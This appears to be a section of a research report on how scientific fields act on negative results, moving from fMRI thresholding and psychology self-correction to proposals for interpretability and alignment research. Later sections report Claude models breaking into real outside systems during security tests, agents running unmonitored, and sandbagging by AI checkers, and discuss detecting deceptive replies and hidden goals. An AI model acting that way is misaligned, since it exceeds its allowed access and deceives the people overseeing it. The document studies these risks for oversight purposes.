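### Thresholds and software in brain imaging

Within a few years, brain imaging researchers became more likely to correct for the number of statistical tests they ran, and software seems to have helped. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for activity. Without this correction, some voxels will seem active by chance, as they did in the scan of a dead salmon.

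In *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018), Yeung found that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected results. How much of an improvement this is depends on which earlier survey one compares it with:

| Years of publication | Papers surveyed | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| 2010–2011 | 100, from six leading journals | 19% |
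| 2010–2011 | 814, from seven leading journals | 6% |
| 2017 | 388, from 125 journals | 4.4% |

Uncorrected results were far rarer in Yeung's survey than in the first survey, but about as common as in the third. Yeung searched for papers in much the same way as the first two surveys, so some of the decline is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain. Two journals issued guidelines on thresholds in 2016, too late to explain most of the decline.

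A correction can also be too weak. Most of the 2017 papers looked for clusters of active voxels. The software first keeps every voxel with a p-value below an initial threshold, then checks whether neighbouring voxels among those kept form a cluster too large to be due to chance. Specialists recommend an initial threshold of 0.001 or lower, because looser ones can produce many false clusters. Of the studies that used the program SPM, 70.9% met this standard, compared with 23.1% of those that used FSL, whose default was 0.01. The figure for FSL had been about 20% in the early 2010s, so several years of published advice had made little difference to people whose software had a looser default. The two groups of users may differ in other ways, but most FSL studies used exactly the default value.

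Yeung concluded that statistical practice had not really changed since the early 2010s. That is fair for the initial threshold in FSL, but if the 41% baseline is roughly right, it is too pessimistic about correction in general.

Researchers who combine the results of many brain-scanning studies reacted faster to advice. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* (Yeung, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) covers 603 papers from 2010 to 2019 that used activation likelihood estimation. In each of the early years, more than 80% of papers corrected their results by controlling the false discovery rate voxel by voxel, which limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as significant. From 2016, the share using this method fell quickly as more papers used one that limits the chance of reporting even a single false cluster.

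In 2016, Simon Eickhoff and colleagues published simulations and advised researchers to avoid the old method. That same year, a new version of GingerALE, the program most of these researchers use, made the recommended method the default. Another paper described errors in earlier versions that had inflated false positives, which gave people a further reason to update. The three events came too close together to separate their effects. Eickhoff and members of the BrainMap team, which develops GingerALE, also helped write the 2022 survey that credits these efforts with the change, so they were judging the effect of their own work.

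Eickhoff's 2016 paper also recommended including at least 17 experiments in each analysis, which software can't arrange through a default setting. In the survey, the average number of experiments showed no significant trend over the decade, and 126 of the 309 papers that reported the number used fewer than 17. Practice changed only where the software's default changed along with the same experts' advice, which suggests that the default mattered. However, finding more experiments also takes far more work than accepting a new setting, and in some areas there may not be enough to find.

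GingerALE was an unusually favourable case, because the program dominated its specialty and its developers agreed with the critics. Where experts disagree, an author can usually cite a respectable source for the older practice. In 2009, for example, Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham argued that strict corrections hide small but real effects. They recommended an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.005 for clusters of at least 10 or 20 voxels, and expected later studies to weed out the false positives.

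More than a decade later, researchers were still citing Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) to justify their thresholds. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found that 152 of 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 did so. Only 30 of the 152 used a threshold that the paper recommended. Another 44 had corrected their results, so they didn't need the justification. The remaining 78 used other uncorrected thresholds, and 51 of these didn't explain why they departed from the recommendation.

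Many of the 78 used a stricter voxel threshold than Lieberman and Cunningham proposed, usually 0.001, so not all the researchers were looking for the most lenient option. But in a later simulation, 0.001 with clusters of ten voxels still gave a 60% to 90% chance of at least one false positive in most common software. None of the papers that used an uncorrected threshold matched the 2009 simulation on all three of threshold, voxel size and smoothing, so the simulation couldn't support their choice. These papers are a small part of the brain imaging literature, but they show how a citation can help a practice survive after most of the field has abandoned it.

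### Rewards for negative results and admitted mistakes

Before anyone collects data for a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and agrees to publish the results, so getting published doesn't depend on what they show. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

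A gap this large is hard to explain without some bias in ordinary papers, but the format may not have caused all of it. Researchers chose the format and may have done so when they doubted the hypothesis. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they are sceptical of the original. The comparison also covers only whether negative results get published, not whether anyone stops using a refuted method sooner.

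The Loss-of-Confidence Project offered researchers a publication in return for admitting a mistake. It began after the psychologist Dana Carney publicly disowned her work on "power poses", the idea that standing in a dominant posture changes how people feel and act. The project invited psychologists to describe a finding they had published but no longer believed because of an error for which they took responsibility. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) presents the 13 statements it received. Julia Strand, for example, had reported that a moving circle on a screen made speech easier to follow, then discovered that a mistake in her program had slowed the responses in the comparison condition. Tal Yarkoni, one of the project's organisers, wrote that his choice of cluster thresholds in a brain imaging study had been "essentially arbitrary".

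In a separate anonymous survey of 316 scientists, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. Thirty-eight respondents (about 12%) had a case that would have met the project's strict criteria, which is about three times the number of statements the project had. The sample was not representative, because the researchers advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists where people interested in research methods were likely to see it.

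The reasons people gave for keeping quiet suggest that a new outlet would solve only part of the problem. The most common, given by 68%, was that they weren't sure enough. Almost half thought nobody had paid the finding much attention anyway, and a third didn't want to hurt their co-authors. About a quarter worried about how others would see them, and a quarter said they had no suitable place to publish a correction, the obstacle the project removed.

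Rohrer and colleagues believe that researchers gain more in their careers from new findings than from corrections, and that this discourages them from reconsidering their work. Their results fit that view but don't test it, because the project made every researcher the same offer and had no comparison group. The 13 original papers had more than 1,500 citations between them before the project published its results, and the team did not measure whether other researchers cited them less after their authors changed their minds.

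## What could make alignment research act on negative results sooner?

Alignment researchers would probably act on negative results sooner if they said in advance what an interpretability method had to show, then tried it on networks where they knew the right answer. Conferences have also begun to set aside space for negative results, but the new rules favour surprising findings and recent papers, so a careful repeat of the saliency critiques would hardly fit them. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on alignment researchers, and the evidence for them comes from neighbouring fields and single cases.

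### Where criticism can appear

The largest machine learning conferences can't make authors withdraw a flawed paper, and generally have no procedure for attaching a correction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this affects criticism. One of the two researchers who introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into numbers, has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but readers could learn of the problem only by piecing together comments from across the internet. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good only against a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

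Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "refutations and critiques" track at NeurIPS and the other leading conferences. Researchers could submit critiques of their own or other people's papers. Reviewers would consider whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about a central claim, and how influential the criticised paper is. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections. The original authors could respond, and might take part in the review. Critics might have to give up anonymity, since their evidence could include public exchanges with those authors.

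Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their proposed track could attract nit-picking and personal attacks, and that critiques can be wrong. In one recent case, researchers reported that a defence against adversarial images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of their examples are refutations they wrote themselves.

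NeurIPS published "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" in 2018, so critics of saliency methods already had a prestigious platform. Linking criticism to the papers it concerns might have helped more. A warning attached to the paper that introduced Guided Backpropagation would have reached anyone who looked that paper up, though not people who cite only a software library. A link could also have shown readers the critics' own correction, which appeared as an erratum in a code repository.

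In 2026, NeurIPS began asking authors to choose a contribution type when they submit to the main track, and one of the types is "Negative Results". As examples, NeurIPS (2026) gives a proof that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and a 2016 paper showing that classical theory couldn't explain why neural networks work on new data. The reviewing guidelines set a high bar for significance and originality. The result must run counter to a popular belief, and the authors must analyse why the result holds instead of just reporting that an experiment failed. They don't have to offer a solution.

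The second change is an official track for reproducibility studies, which test whether published claims hold up. It grew out of a challenge that began in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that such studies are hard to reward in a field that prizes novelty, and that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. A study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also requires it to concern work published since 2025.

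A careful repeat of the 2018 randomisation tests probably wouldn't qualify at NeurIPS as a negative result, because it would no longer surprise anyone, or for the reproducibility track, because the original is too old. Yet people often need a second, unsurprising confirmation before they give up a method they rely on. TMLR could still publish the study, but it wouldn't reach the conference audience. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have announced how many papers it accepted in either category, although reproducibility track authors were due to hear in October 2026.

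Smaller venues make negative results easier to publish. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) had its seventh edition in 2026, alongside the EMNLP conference in Budapest. It accepts papers of up to four pages on topics such as simple baselines that do suspiciously well, or results that change with the random starting weights. For 2026 the organisers planned to let researchers reporting negative results name the work that had reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it. This would bring the criticism to the people best placed to answer it, but few doctors who use heatmaps will attend.

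### Saying what an explanation must show

A critic can refute only a definite claim. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a privacy method, never defined "private", so nobody could show that the method wasn't private. Similarly, nobody can refute the claim in a caption that a network "focuses on the tumour" unless the author says what the heatmap would look like if the network did not.

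Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, offer a model of how to be more definite. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, though their scorecard is not official policy. The first part of the card names the method and software version, the intended user and task, and the conditions under which the method fails. The second part reports four measurements:

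| Criterion | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly | Rotate the image or simulate a lower X-ray dose |
| Plausibility | Whether it matches what an expert would point to | Measure its overlap with the lesion |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether it reflects what the model computes | Randomise the weights, or use a simple model whose reasoning is visible |
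| Usefulness | Whether it helps someone do the task | Compare clinicians with and without it |

They tried out the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had a lesion at an exactly known position. They compared Eigen-CAM with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect. Both methods' heatmaps varied noticeably with X-ray dose and rotation, even when the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps overlapped better with the lesions and did better on fidelity.

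One of their fidelity examples is less convincing. When they covered the most highlighted part of an image, the heatmap changed a lot but the prediction did not. They count this in the method's favour, but if the network gives the same answer without the highlighted region, that region may not have mattered much.

Alignment researchers should also test a method's fidelity before its plausibility. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass on plausibility first, which saves effort when the model is known to be sound. When it isn't, this order can lead researchers to discard maps that reveal real faults. In Lago and colleagues' own example, a classifier relies on patient information in the background of a scan, so a faithful map would highlight that information and score badly on plausibility.

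The card has no pass mark, so each user must set one. Suppose a laboratory wants to use an SAE latent to detect deceptive replies from a model, and accepts the latent if it catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on one honest reply in 1,000. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies will contain 100 deceptive ones. The latent will catch 90 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real. The laboratory might find that acceptable for choosing which replies a person should read, but not for shutting a model down. Writing down the purpose and the pass mark beforehand takes an afternoon and makes it harder to find a new purpose for the latent after it fails.

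The likely failure is that people fill in the card with tests they know the method will pass. A reviewer or a colleague who doesn't want the method to succeed should help choose the tests.

### Null models and planted faults

Conference reviewers could require authors to report a null-model baseline alongside their main result, which means running the same analysis on a network that can't contain what they are looking for. A research lead could require this sooner. Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of a review with 80% accuracy from a trained network and 70% from a random one, where guessing would give 50%. Two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing then doesn't depend on what the network learned.

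Such baselines have already exposed misleading results from SAEs and probes. There is less evidence that requiring them would change a whole field, because when a cancer journal required proof of cell identity, most of the bad data went to other journals.

Training 20 null models takes little compute for a probe, but training 20 extra SAEs on a large model could take 20 times as much compute as the original experiment. Even one random copy would show whether a high score is unusual, so a requirement could start with one. The greater danger is that researchers start treating passing this test as proof that an explanation is correct.

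Planted faults are a harder test, as the experiments with hospital tags and trojans showed for saliency maps. In alignment research, the fault might be a hidden goal. The testers should not know what the goal is, and they should also test models without one, because a method that reports a hidden goal in every model is useless.

Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 small networks for each planted signal. Nobody could afford to do that with the largest language models, so funders or laboratories would have to build a shared set of medium-sized ones. Developers would then tune their methods to that set unless its owners kept some of the planted faults secret and replaced them regularly.

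Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, argues in part that experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely". That inference is weak if accidental misalignment is subtler than the kind researchers create on purpose. Missing a planted fault is therefore stronger evidence against a method than finding one is in its favour.

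### Warnings in the software

Warnings in software may reach people who never read a critique. Developers of interpretability libraries could show one when someone requests a Guided Backpropagation map for a particular class, because the evidence counts against that use. They could also keep a doubtful method available but stop making it the default. Practice in brain imaging changed quickly when software defaults changed, although experts were also recommending the same changes at the time.

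Writing the warning takes hours, but agreeing on what it should say takes longer because critics still dispute the randomisation tests. A useful warning would name the failed use, link to the evidence and suggest an alternative. A vague notice that "saliency maps can mislead" would appear so often that users would learn to ignore it, and they wouldn't know what to do instead.

The effect on alignment research might be small, since large laboratories write many of their own tools. But a few engineers inside a laboratory can change a default for everyone there in a day, although people outside might not learn why.

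### Paying for replications

A funder could pay an independent team to repeat an important result soon after other people start to build on it. Interest in SAEs grew sharply in October 2023, and the comparisons of SAEs with dense probes that changed DeepMind's plans came out in early 2025. If someone had commissioned those comparisons at the start of 2024, the field might have had them a year earlier. This is speculation. Nobody seems to have tested whether paying for replications makes machine learning researchers drop bad methods sooner, and the reproducibility track offers researchers recognition instead of money.

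The cost of replication would vary widely. A student can rerun an attribution method on a public image classifier with one graphics card, but repeating a sparse autoencoder study on a frontier model takes far more computing, and outsiders can't do it at all if the model is private. Funders would be tempted to pay for the cheap replications, which may not be the ones that matter. They could avoid this by first choosing which claims to test, based on how many safety decisions depend on them.

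Money could also distort the results. A team has a reason to find a failure if it wants attention, and a reason not to if its members hope for jobs at the original laboratory. The fee should therefore be the same whatever the team finds.

### Laboratories that publish their own failures

Laboratories are often the first to learn that a method has failed, because they try it on models nobody else can use. DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders shows that a single report of such a failure can have a large effect.

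In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported failures of a different kind. In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, and Anthropic discovered the gap in August only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

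So expecting an outside reader made the disclosure more complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlights other embarrassing admissions, including that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a laboratory chooses what to publish. If it reports three failed methods, readers can't tell whether it tried four or 40. The laboratory could solve this by listing each planned test in an internal register before running it, and letting someone outside inspect the register. Companies will resist publishing details that help competitors, but reporting that a method didn't beat a linear probe usually reveals little they could use.

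### Outside review of safety claims

A company that uses interpretability to argue that its model is safe has a strong interest in that conclusion, so someone outside the company should check the argument. METR's work on Anthropic shows how far outside review has progressed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

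Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Something other than interpretability persuaded the reviewers, and none of the eight main claims in the section they reviewed is about interpretability. It can enter the argument through a sub-claim that relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, since such assessments have combined interpretability with simulated scenarios. The review is therefore a good example of outsiders testing a safety argument, but it doesn't show how they would test an interpretability method.

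*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify which features mattered causally. This assessment depends on two kinds of method that critics have found inadequate for some purposes, though not necessarily this one. A reviewer could ask whether a random network yields features with equally convincing labels, whether switching a feature off has the effect its attribution score predicts, and whether a dense probe would have detected the same behaviour. A company could answer all three without releasing the model.

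Reviewers are getting better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

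However, readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that there were redactions and describe them in general terms, which is much better than silence. But the public still has to trust the reviewer, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

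More access helps only if there is something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For interpretability, a completed scorecard would answer part of this objection. The company would state what the method had to detect and how often it could be wrong, and the reviewer would test those claims.

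### Can AI agents run the checks?

AI agents can already write code, run experiments and draft papers with little supervision, so they could make many of these checks take much less human work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would have needed more than 17 years to do the same. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

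Deciding whether a study is sound is harder. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 1,099 research proposals, taken from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and stripped of results. Reviewers had rated 641 of the studies as sound and 458 as unsound. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

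Suppose that 50 of 100 proposals are sound. With the ordinary prompt, the average model would approve 83 proposals, including 37 unsound ones. With the strict prompt, it would approve 28, including 10 unsound ones, and reject 32 sound ones. GPT-5.4, one of the best models, rejected 65% of unsound proposals and approved 75% of sound ones with the ordinary prompt, but it rejected every proposal with the strict prompt.

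The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, which might have made the comparison unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The study didn't measure how well people would predict one another's verdicts, so some of the models' errors may reflect disagreement among experts. Stronger models have also come out since.

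The models were much better at spotting gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Experts on saliency maps still disagree about whether a random network is the right null model for a particular claim. That question is subtler, and closer to the cases the models got wrong.

For now, AI agents are more useful for running tests that people have specified than for deciding whether researchers should keep using a method. A conference could have an agent rerun each submitted interpretability analysis on a network with random weights and give the result to the reviewers. The reproducibility track already invites studies that use AI to replicate papers.

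Alignment researchers have another reason to be careful with AI checkers, which may be the kind of system they are worried about. Anthropic's report treats sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, as one of its threats. Anyone who relies on AI checkers should slip in some studies with known errors and count how many the checkers miss. Honest mistakes can also make a check unreliable. In Anthropic's first search, some of the transcripts were missing and nobody noticed for weeks.

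### Dropping a good method too soon

If researchers act on criticism sooner, they will also act sooner on bad criticism. Anyone who gave up Guided Backpropagation in 2018 because of a claim its critics later withdrew may have lost a useful tool. Such losses are hard to notice because researchers rarely go back to study a method they have abandoned.

Acting on a single critique is riskiest when most of the methods under suspicion are sound. Suppose that 20 methods in 100 are unfit for some purpose, and that critiques reject 90% of the unfit methods and 20% of the sound ones. If researchers drop every method that one critique rejects, they will lose 18 unfit methods and 16 sound ones, so almost half of the dropped methods will be sound. If they wait until a second critique agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, they will drop about 16 unfit methods and only three sound ones.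 Two papers by the same team using the same code would not give this protection.

Each of the measures above can go wrong in its own way, and needs its own safeguard:

| Measure | How it could sink a sound method | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations track | A mistaken critique gains the conference's authority | The original authors reply, and critiques can receive linked corrections too |
| Scorecard | The method fails at a task it was never meant for | The verdict covers only the stated purpose |
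| Null models | A faithful method may rightly give similar results on both networks | Authors justify the choice of null model before seeing the results |
| Planted faults | The fault happens to suit a rival method | Testers plant several kinds and report each separately |
| Software warnings | The warning outlives the evidence for it | It carries a review date, and the method stays available |
| Paid replication | The new team uses the wrong settings | The original authors comment on the plan first |
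| Published failures | One team's poor attempt puts others off | The team releases its code and lists what it didn't try |
| Outside review | Reviewers reject evidence they couldn't see in full | They state what was missing, and the company can respond |
| AI checkers | A strict prompt rejects most sound work | A person confirms each rejection |

All these safeguards take time, and waiting can be dangerous if a laboratory is using the method to decide whether to release a model. After one credible critique, the laboratory could stop counting the method as evidence that a model is safe, while its researchers continue using it to look for problems that they then confirm by other means. The laboratory would lose some reassurance for a few months if the critique turned out to be wrong, but would avoid relying on a faulty method during the debate if the critique was right.
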